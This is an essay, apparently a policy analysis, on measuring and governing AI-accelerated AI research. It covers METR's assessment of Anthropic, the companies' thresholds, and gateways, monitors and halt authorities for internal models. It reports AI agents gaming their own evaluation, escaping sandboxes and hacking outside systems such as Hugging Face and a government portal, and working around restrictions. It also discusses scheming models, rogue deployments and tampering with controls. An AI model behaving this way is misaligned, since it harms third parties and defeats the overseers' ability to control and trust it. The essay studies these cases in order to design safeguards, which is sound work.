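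They agreed less about what would follow. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies, and the group was split on whether governments should set "red lines" that AI development may not cross. Almost all favoured more transparency.

Twenty-five interviews are a small sample, and most researchers do not decide what their employer releases. Since the interviews, Anthropic has limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, but Pistillo lists Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as models that companies appear to have used internally and then released to the public. So far companies have usually released their models after a delay, but a delay may be enough to keep outsiders from seeing major progress. If progress were 10 times faster, a six-month delay like GPT-4's would hide what would otherwise be five years of progress.

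### How outsiders might find out sooner

Governments can learn what is happening inside AI companies before a quarterly summary arrives, because thousands of people work at these companies and some of them talk to journalists, officials and friends at rival laboratories. Companies also announce a good deal to impress investors and recruits. In a July 2026 release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, for example, Representative Houchin cited an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Dramatic incidents like this become public quickly, but a gradual rise in the speed of research is much less newsworthy, and people inside the company might disagree about whether it was happening.

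A software-only takeoff might hardly change a company's total power use, because it can run on chips moved from serving customers to research. A takeoff that needed new data centres would be easier to detect, since data centres draw a lot of power and cloud providers know roughly how much computing their customers rent. Customers might notice a software-only takeoff if the company raised prices, tightened usage limits or stopped releasing new models. These changes would not prove that a takeoff had begun, but they would give officials a good reason to ask the company about it.

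Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times the California limit for one violation. Losing the European market would also hurt the company, but it would not directly stop it from running a research model in California.

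The Commission is already interested in what happens inside companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had reportedly asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. Moving from questions to a formal investigation, which is only the start of enforcement, will therefore have taken at least six or seven weeks. At a multiple of 10, that is well over a year of progress.

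National governments can act faster than this if they are alarmed enough. A president can summon a chief executive the same day and does not always need a new statute to demand information. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War emergency law, to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions a new executive order on AI security that the White House issued in 2026. An emergency response would still need officials who understood the situation and knew what to order the company to do.

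The claim that public institutions would be too late is a bit too strong. Officials would probably know that AI was doing most of the research at a leading company, since the companies are already close to announcing this. They would be much less likely to know how fast the research speedup was growing. With a window of a few months, only an emergency intervention would arrive in time, and it would depend heavily on what the company had measured and was willing to show.

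### Proposals for earlier sight

Chan and colleagues want governments to supervise frontier companies through embedded auditors, outsiders who work inside the company and see its systems as they develop. Kwon and Casper describe a similar arrangement at American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. An embedded auditor could learn of a new internal model on the day staff began using it, instead of up to three months later. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that such access is practical, although Anthropic invited METR in.

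Seeing a problem early only helps if the auditor can tell someone with the power to act. An auditor bound by a strict confidentiality agreement might watch the whole takeoff and be unable to warn anyone outside the company. The auditor's contract should name an official to contact, specify what the auditor may tell that person without the company's permission, and prevent the company from ending the arrangement at short notice. Several auditors from different organisations would be harder to pressure than one, but would also increase the risk of leaks to rivals.

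Chan and colleagues also propose that companies report a few indicators: how much of their AI research is done by AI, how fast capability is improving, how they allocate research spending, and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. These reports would fill the biggest gap in the state laws, which cover catastrophic risk but not the speed of AI progress. Once a company tracks these indicators, it should also be able to report them quickly.

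In a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about internal models in four areas: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. From these, an official could learn what a model can do, what the company lets it do, what would stop it from causing harm, and who is in charge. For each area, they weigh the benefits of disclosure against its risks and consider how to reduce those risks. They intend the list both for public documents such as system cards and for the private reports that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code require. Private reports seem better for anything that would help a rival or a thief, such as the details of a research method or a weakness in monitoring. But there is little reason to keep secret the name of the person who approves internal use.

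The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a fair argument against writing technical requirements into a statute, but it also applies to a reporting schedule set in days or months.

A company could change the schedule without waiting for a legislature, because SB 53 lets it set another reasonable one. It could promise a new summary whenever capability has advanced by as much as it used to in three months. If progress were 10 times as fast, this would mean a summary about every nine days. Nobody could write a full risk assessment that often, and the Office of Emergency Services would struggle to keep up with reading them, so most summaries would have to be a single page of indicators, with a full assessment when one of the indicators jumped.

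## Measuring the speed-up and fixing triggers

A page of indicators is useful only if its numbers go up when AI progress speeds up. Most numbers AI companies publish measure something else, such as how much work AI does or how much faster employees feel they work. These can change a lot while the models improve only slightly faster.

### What the usual indicators measure

The share of code written by AI is probably the best-known indicator. At Anthropic it rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, so it can rise by at most another 20 points there, however much research speeds up.

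The amount of code per engineer has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as lines were before 2025, coding agents alone have still more than doubled a researcher's total output under all the standard economic models. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality is a strong one, although many of Anthropic's staff thought by May 2026 that Claude's code was about as good as their own.

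The share of research led by AI is closer to what a company needs to know. At Anthropic it had reached 26% by September. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated the company's data and projected that Claude would lead its research by mid-2027, with close to full automation by the end of that year. But the share gives equal weight to routine and decisive tasks. In October, AI working without human help still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

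A company can also count agent workdays per researcher, meaning the days of human work that one researcher's AI agents do in a day. This requires an estimate of how long a person would have taken, and the work may not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years. That is about a thousand workdays, but Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done. OpenAI's July figure is a 100-fold rise in six months in the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI. It needs no such estimate, but it measures only how much computing the company's agents use.

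One way to estimate the speed-up is to ask staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic should publish the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it, and state its own view precisely.

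People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Experiments now tend to underestimate the speed-up. METR (2026) treats the speed-up measured in its second study as a likely lower bound, because the study systematically missed the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest users of AI as well.

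By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Nobody thinks the company's models are improving 12 times as fast, but that is compatible with the reported gain. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a useful example. Suppose that in a normal year a company gets 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, or 9 times the "effective" computing. Doubling the rate of progress means getting two years' worth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective computing. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

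Cotra adds that researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times, rising to perhaps 10 after several months because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. If labour has a weight of 0.7 rather than 0.5, tripling the pace takes a bit less than 5 times the labour.

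A trigger that refers to "a 2-fold speed-up" is almost meaningless until someone states what has to double. Staff estimated that their output had quadrupled by March.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best measurement of the progress multiple at any company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). METR is funded by donations and took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

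METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

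The public part of the case is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers statistical noise, but the choice of method matters more. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

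Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put it at 1.5 or more in late September, and a later card put it at about 1.7. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that nothing had changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. A government relying on public benchmarks would also have had difficulty seeing the change.

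METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. By simple arithmetic, that is about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the rate of progress, so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make important contributions on its own.

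Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent and removed most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

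Several other details affect how far to trust the result. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that companies might later deny it access if it criticises their redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which is a good sign. Still, the public evidence alone supports only the vague conclusion that progress has sped up by a factor of somewhere between 1.1 and 3.

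The figure could be wrong in either direction. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look bigger than it is. But the earlier period also includes most of 2025, when Anthropic's engineers already had coding agents, so it is not quite a baseline without AI.

The 1.9 is also an average over a year. If the multiple rose steadily from 1 in October 2025, it would have to reach 2.8 by October 2026 to average 1.9. Outsiders can't tell whether it did, but a company planning for the next six months should care more about the latest multiple than the average.

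The result surprised experts. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a multiple of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### The companies' thresholds

The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for automated AI research, but they use different measures and attach different consequences.

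| Policy | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause | Risk reports with outside review, plus goals for security, logging and alignment testing |
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Models help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
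| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, for example to twice the historical rate | Stronger security and a safety review |
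| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | Models can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Still stronger security and a safety review |

Companies revise these policies often, so anyone relying on a threshold should check the latest text. Anthropic issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The last was still in force on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

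Anthropic's doubling test requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that the automation of research is a substantial cause, so that further acceleration seems likely. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can act on a forecast.

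Anthropic defines this threshold more firmly than it commits to acting on it. Most of what it plans to do at the threshold comes from its safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals that it will grade itself on, not hard commitments. Its firmest duty is to publish risk reports that at least one qualified and disinterested outside party reviews. It also lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should take, but says it cannot commit to taking them on its own.

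OpenAI's Critical level has the strongest consequence of the five, but it could be triggered late. OpenAI would confirm a fivefold speed-up only after it had lasted three months, by which time the company would have made 15 months of progress at the old pace. The alternative test, a superhuman research agent, could be met earlier if the company is willing to say it has one. Google DeepMind's acceleration level would also be reached only after the acceleration had happened.

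If METR is right about Anthropic, a company moving at the same speed would be at or near Google DeepMind's acceleration level but well short of OpenAI's speed threshold for Critical. The same research programme could therefore lead one company to tighten its security but let another continue under its existing rules.

### The dispute over a factor of 2

METR had already found problems with Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in February 2026. In a risk report that month, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the argument relied heavily on unpublished evidence from internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used the model.

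METR thought the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. The more serious criticism was that Anthropic had looked for full automation and missed the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before then.

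METR accepted the conclusion anyway because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI was speeding up its work. In the public version of its next risk report, it described the gain from AI as large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) told investors that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

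*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private numbers to calculate a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

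METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that these models posed a low catastrophic risk. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its best guess, which was under 2. But the uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2. METR's interval in November was 1.5 to 2.8, and with a range that wide, a company can't tell readers whether its speed-up is above or below 2. Anthropic left the sentence about exceeding 2 out of the public version, although it was the one that mattered most to readers.

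The company changed its position within three months. In an amended prospectus for its share sale, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published, it told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the reason. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, puts that model below the threshold, though with some uncertainty.

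Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's whole research effort. But an Anthropic engineer who read both that week might well have wondered whether the threshold applied to the model they were using.

### How triggers fail

Vague wording is the most obvious weakness. Anthropic's test depends on what the company "expects", on what is "plausible" and on what is "substantially" due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read only the redacted public version of the report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion days later, but based it on future models. When the company rewrote its policy in February, it admitted that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible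 Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

Late data would do more harm in a fast takeoff, because an assessment takes the same number of weeks however fast the models are improving.

| Step | Time taken | Progress at a multiple of 2 | Progress at a multiple of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the July 15 models to press coverage of the August report | 30 days | 2 months | 10 months |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 5 months | 2 years 1 month |
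| From the July 15 models to METR's published review | 16 weeks | 7 months | 3 years 1 month |

METR's assessment was still reasonably up to date when it came out at a multiple of 2, but at a multiple of 10 it would have described a company two years behind the real one. Faster assessments would be possible, but they would rely more on automated data and less on the interviews where METR heard about the signs of life.

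The company also evaluates its own work, and has a lot of money riding on the results. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's figures on code and productivity were self-reported, unaudited, and published days after the company filed to go public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic is telling investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

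Investors like to hear that research is speeding up, so a company has a reason to exaggerate its acceleration. It also has a reason to report a figure just below any threshold that would bring new duties or bad headlines. A claim that research is much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", fits both incentives, though Anthropic may simply have reported its best guess.

The clearest statement came in a prospectus, perhaps because a company that misleads investors there can face expensive lawsuits, whereas it risks little by being vague in a voluntary risk report.

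Companies can also move a threshold as they approach it. In 2025 Anthropic's policy included a lower threshold, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, saturated most of the automated tests for it. The policy that took effect later that month replaced the old system, and its version 3.4 has no equivalent threshold. Anthropic had a respectable argument for the new policy, since replacing a junior researcher may not be dangerous in itself. But a company will nearly always have a respectable argument for such a change, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the argument is sound or just convenient. A simple remedy is for companies to keep reporting against the old threshold for about a year after replacing it.

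Most of the other weaknesses are also fairly easy to fix if the company acts before it gets close to the threshold. It can write down which models count (including unreleased ones), which earlier period is the baseline, how to calculate the multiple, and who calculates it. It also needs a rule for uncertainty. Suppose the trigger is a multiple of 2 and the latest estimate is METR's, which is 1.9 with an interval that reaches 2.8. The trigger would not fire under a rule that uses the central estimate, but it would under a rule that fires unless the whole interval is below 2. The second rule seems better for an early warning, since a false alarm leads to some extra testing, while missing a real speed-up could lose the company most of the window.

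The trigger level should also allow for the delay in measuring the speed-up. If the speed-up multiple doubles every four months, a company that takes 16 weeks to learn that it has passed 2 will be close to 4 by then. To have stricter rules in place at 4, it has to set the trigger at about 2, or lower if the rules take time to put into effect.

Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding requirements attached. A multiple of 1.5 would be a natural choice, and METR's entire interval is already at or above it. Crossing it could oblige the company to re-estimate the multiple every month and show the result to someone outside the research teams. METR did its assessment with two and a half people, so a large laboratory could easily afford a team of that size to measure continuously.

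## Rules for using a new model inside the company

A trigger brings stricter rules into force only if somebody has already written them. The rules can cover each stage of a new model's use inside the company, in order. Staff test the model before anyone uses it, then give it limited access and withhold permission for actions that are hard to undo. A person must approve training its successor, the company records what the model does, and everyone knows in advance who can lift a halt.

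### What the rules have to prevent

In April 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published an early set of proposals in a primer by Stix and colleagues. The primer concentrates on two scenarios. In the first, a company unknowingly assigns its AI research to a scheming model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend. The model gains access to computing power and code through its ordinary work, and might even replace some of the safety researchers who are supposed to catch it. In the second, an intelligence explosion gives one company so much power, without outsiders noticing, that it disrupts democratic institutions. Internal rules can do a lot about a scheming model but much less about a company that wants the power, since the company writes the rules.

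*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents might also set up an unauthorised deployment on the developer's own servers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. It expected this to change substantially within months.

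The companies had no right to approve the report, but they could redact their non-public information and leave the pilot silently until they had approved the use of that information. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. Any errors in the report therefore probably favour the companies.

In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated over five days to manipulate their own evaluation, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, described the incident in a letter to the prime minister, which ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises.

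OpenAI had the right kind of rule, but nobody noticed for five days that it had failed. The public also learned less about the incident than it might have. In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, GovAI describes the investigation as limited and voluntary. The investigation produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

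### Testing before the first use

Stix and colleagues want companies to test specifically for scheming before they use a model internally, and to have ways of controlling a model that might be scheming. They also propose that companies write a system card before internal use and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. The card would then be ready weeks or months earlier, when it could still affect the decision about internal use.

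Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is the clearest example of such a test. The company's risk reports follow a separate schedule and can come weeks later. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie stricter rules to their capability thresholds. According to ai-monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has classed as "High" for AI self-improvement. These thresholds have no effect until someone has measured the model, so a company also needs a review tied to first use.

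Anthropic has since asked Congress to consider a much longer initial wait, of 60 to 90 days, before significantly more capable frontier models help to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). One day is enough to run automated tests and read some of the results, but two or three months could also give outside testers time to run their own tests and the company time to fix what they found.

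The wait would also slow down the takeoff. If every generation had to wait 60 to 90 days, a company could get through only about four to six generations in a year, even if training took no time. The word "significantly" leaves a loophole, because a company could make a series of small improvements and never have to wait. It would be better to add up the improvements since the last full review and start a new wait once the total passes a fixed amount, such as three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

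### Access and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access to internal models, based on who needs access and possibly on security clearance. They took this partly from industries that handle dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, which commonly limit internal access. They chose these industries because their potential harms resemble AI's in speed, scale and irreversibility. AI systems can also have access to other AI systems, so a list of approved employees is of little use if any of their agents can pass work to the new model.

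Limits on what the model itself can do probably matter more. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has the most detailed plan. In it, a research model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and can act on the world only through a single gateway. The gateway is ordinary software, not an AI model. It carries out only operations people have approved in advance, records everything, and can stop any action immediately. The model therefore can't propose one action and run another, or keep running after an order to halt.

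A gateway like this has to work, and even simple software can fail because of small details in its input. *From Software Factory to Solution Factory* (2026) studied a group of AI agents that improved their own written rules, with human approval, across several projects. Some of the system's automatic checks failed silently. The recurring causes included inputs with more than one item, stray spaces and differences in how computers mark the end of a line. The paper recommends having a tester who did not write the checks test them on such inputs.

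On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had sometimes worked around a restriction when it could not finish an evaluation task, and had once submitted a form on a real website that it should have left alone. The company said the impact was minimal, but it switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until its monitoring is proven, according to Neely's *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task* (2026). Neely, an adviser on AI governance, likes this response because it changes the environment instead of relying on asking the model to behave better.

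Neely also distinguishes a budget alert from a spending limit. An alert works only if somebody reads it, whereas a limit pauses the work. The same applies to computing power inside an AI company. If a research agent may use a certain number of chips for a day, the system that assigns the chips should enforce that number, because a manager may not read an emailed alert sent overnight.

### Which actions need a person

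Under the Centre's plan, human researchers sort the expected actions into risk tiers before each project begins. Routine work goes ahead at full speed. People must read and approve a written case for anything harder to reverse. Ginns and colleagues give the examples of changing the training process that will produce the next model and the evaluations that people will use to judge it.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests weighing, in each case, how much the change affects, what evidence shows that it is safe, who authorised it, and whether the company could recover from it. The paper also points out that, in physical systems, restoring the software and containing the consequences outside it are separate tasks. The Hugging Face incident shows that this applies to purely digital systems too. OpenAI could shut down its agents, but it could not undo a break-in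 at another company.

A company that wanted to write its own tiers might start with something like this:

| Research action | Can the company undo it? | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Run a small experiment in the sandbox | Yes, by deleting the results | None in advance, but monitors check it |
| Change code that many projects share | Usually, if it notices in time | One person outside the project |
| Change the tests or monitoring for the next model | Only in part, since later decisions will have relied on them | Written case and human sign-off |
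| Train or promote a successor | Only in part, since the new model may already have done work | Written case and human sign-off, every time |
| Act on systems outside the company | Often not | Barred unless a person approves that exact action |

The same action can belong in different tiers, depending on the set-up. A model that drafts code for a person to check is less worrying than the same model when it can change the checks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American nonprofit, has begun a project on where to draw such lines. IST (2026) announced it in August, in partnership with the Future of Life Institute and with a grant of $875,000. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

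Asking about configurations seems right, because a company can see how it has set up a model much more easily than it can measure the model's capabilities. For example, "Can this model change the tests that it or its successor must pass?" is a yes-or-no question that a company can answer in an afternoon without relying on a confidence interval.

### Training the successor

Ginns and colleagues want a human to sign off whenever a company creates or promotes a successor model. This requirement is meant to slow the loop in which each generation of models helps build the next.

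It is hard to define a successor. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments as directed by humans. If every experimental model counts as a successor, people will have so many approval forms to sign that they will soon stop reading them. If only models with a public name count, the model that does the research could change several times without anyone's approval.

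It seems more sensible to require sign-off at promotion, when a model first gets the permissions of the research model it replaces, and also before any training run above a stated size. The company could then train small experimental models without a signature, but would need one before letting any of them take over its research.

The person who signs also needs powers that the model can't change. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that an AI system may propose a new safeguard but should not be the only one to approve it. The paper recommends that the system be unable to modify the final approval of changes, the root of the permission system, or the authority to restore an earlier version. It bases this on cases in which AI systems tampered with their controls, and says that only further tests will show whether keeping these out of the system's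 control works. A company can ask its engineers whether the research model, with its present permissions, could edit the code that checks for the signature.

### Keeping a record and reading it

In the Centre's plan, the gateway, not the model, writes every action to a tamper-evident record and keeps a copy outside the company, so the model can't hide what it did. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* proposes linking each accepted update to its source, the evidence for it, whoever verified it, any change in permissions, and whatever now depends on it. A company that discovers a bad update can then find everything built on top of it. Otherwise, the company might have to throw away months of work or, more likely, find reasons to keep that work.

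Records do not help much if people read them late. *Who Noticed?* (Neely, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that got into a statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency, on June 18. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, and the agency learned of it from an email after 85 days. At a progress multiple of 2, 54 days bring as much progress as three and a half months did at the old pace. At a multiple of 10, they bring as much as 18 months did, and the agent might have been replaced several times before anyone learned what it had done.

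In October, OpenAI told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it had waited to understand the facts before informing those affected, and had learned that it is better to tell them early, even with partial information. A company could set a rule in advance that states whom to call first and by when.

On a smaller scale, people read the complaints from Google DeepMind's simulated conference of a hundred AI agents only after it ended. Complaints read after a run can improve the next one, but they come too late to stop the current one. Letting agents report problems is a rather good idea and takes little effort, but a company that does this has to assign somebody to read the reports while the work is still going on and give that person the authority to pause it.

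### Who can lift a halt

Halting a run is easy under the Centre's plan, because either of the two AI monitors watching the research model can freeze it on its own judgment, at machine speed. One monitor comes from the same company as the research model and checks every action before it happens. Only a model of similar ability could check everything, but such a model may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. The other monitor therefore comes from a different AI company. It must approve every non-routine action, and it checks samples of the routine ones.

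Only a human from an independent external review panel can end the freeze. The panel reports to a government body and can bypass the company's board.

Stix and colleagues would leave the final say with the company. They recommend an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. Governments would receive information and help to plan for emergencies. Jackson's question about configurations is compatible with either arrangement, since somebody must still judge whether a project's set-up is safe. Anthropic's current practice is closest to Stix and colleagues' proposal, although at Anthropic one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision about risk.

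The main argument for an outside panel is that a manager who expects a rival to catch up within weeks will want to believe that the alarm was false. Outsiders have less to lose from waiting, which makes them less biased but also gives them less reason to hurry. If a false alarm freezes the whole research programme once a week and the panel takes two days to clear it, the company loses more than a quarter of its research time. It would soon ask for less sensitive monitors, and the request would be reasonable.

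The plan also depends on bodies that do not exist yet. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that a company would have to be willing, or legally required, to let another provider's model watch its research. A company preparing on its own can't create a government body, but it could hire a small outside panel, keep one member on call at all hours, and promise a first answer within, say, six hours. Two employees from outside the project could lift freezes on routine work. Lifting a freeze that involves the next model's training, tests or monitoring should require the panel's consent, because mistakes in those areas are the hardest for a company to correct later.

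The conditions for restarting matter as much as who makes the decision. AISI, for example, paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its tests took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. It committed to resuming them only after it had tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring, and reviewed how it designs the tests and their environments. By October 1 it had made these changes and could resume most of its evaluation work, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

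AISI itself judged whether it had met the conditions, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. But it had already published the conditions, so it could not quietly relax them. It also had no competitors, which must have made waiting easier.

Ginns and colleagues tested their structure on five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had already done in real experiments. The structure stopped three of them before they took effect. That result is believable for a plan with so many layers, and more useful than a perfect score would have been. However, the test was done only on paper, and the designers ran it themselves.

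Any company could test its own rules against a real case in the same way. A gateway should block an attack like the one in the Hugging Face incident, because breaking into another company would not be on the list of approved operations. The five days of coordination before the attack would be harder for a monitor to catch, because each step might look routine on its own.

### When people cannot keep up

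All these rules require human attention, and there is already too little of it. According to ai-monitor, an OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for each day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spent all day checking agents would have had two hours for each hour of agent work in January, but would have only about ten minutes now.

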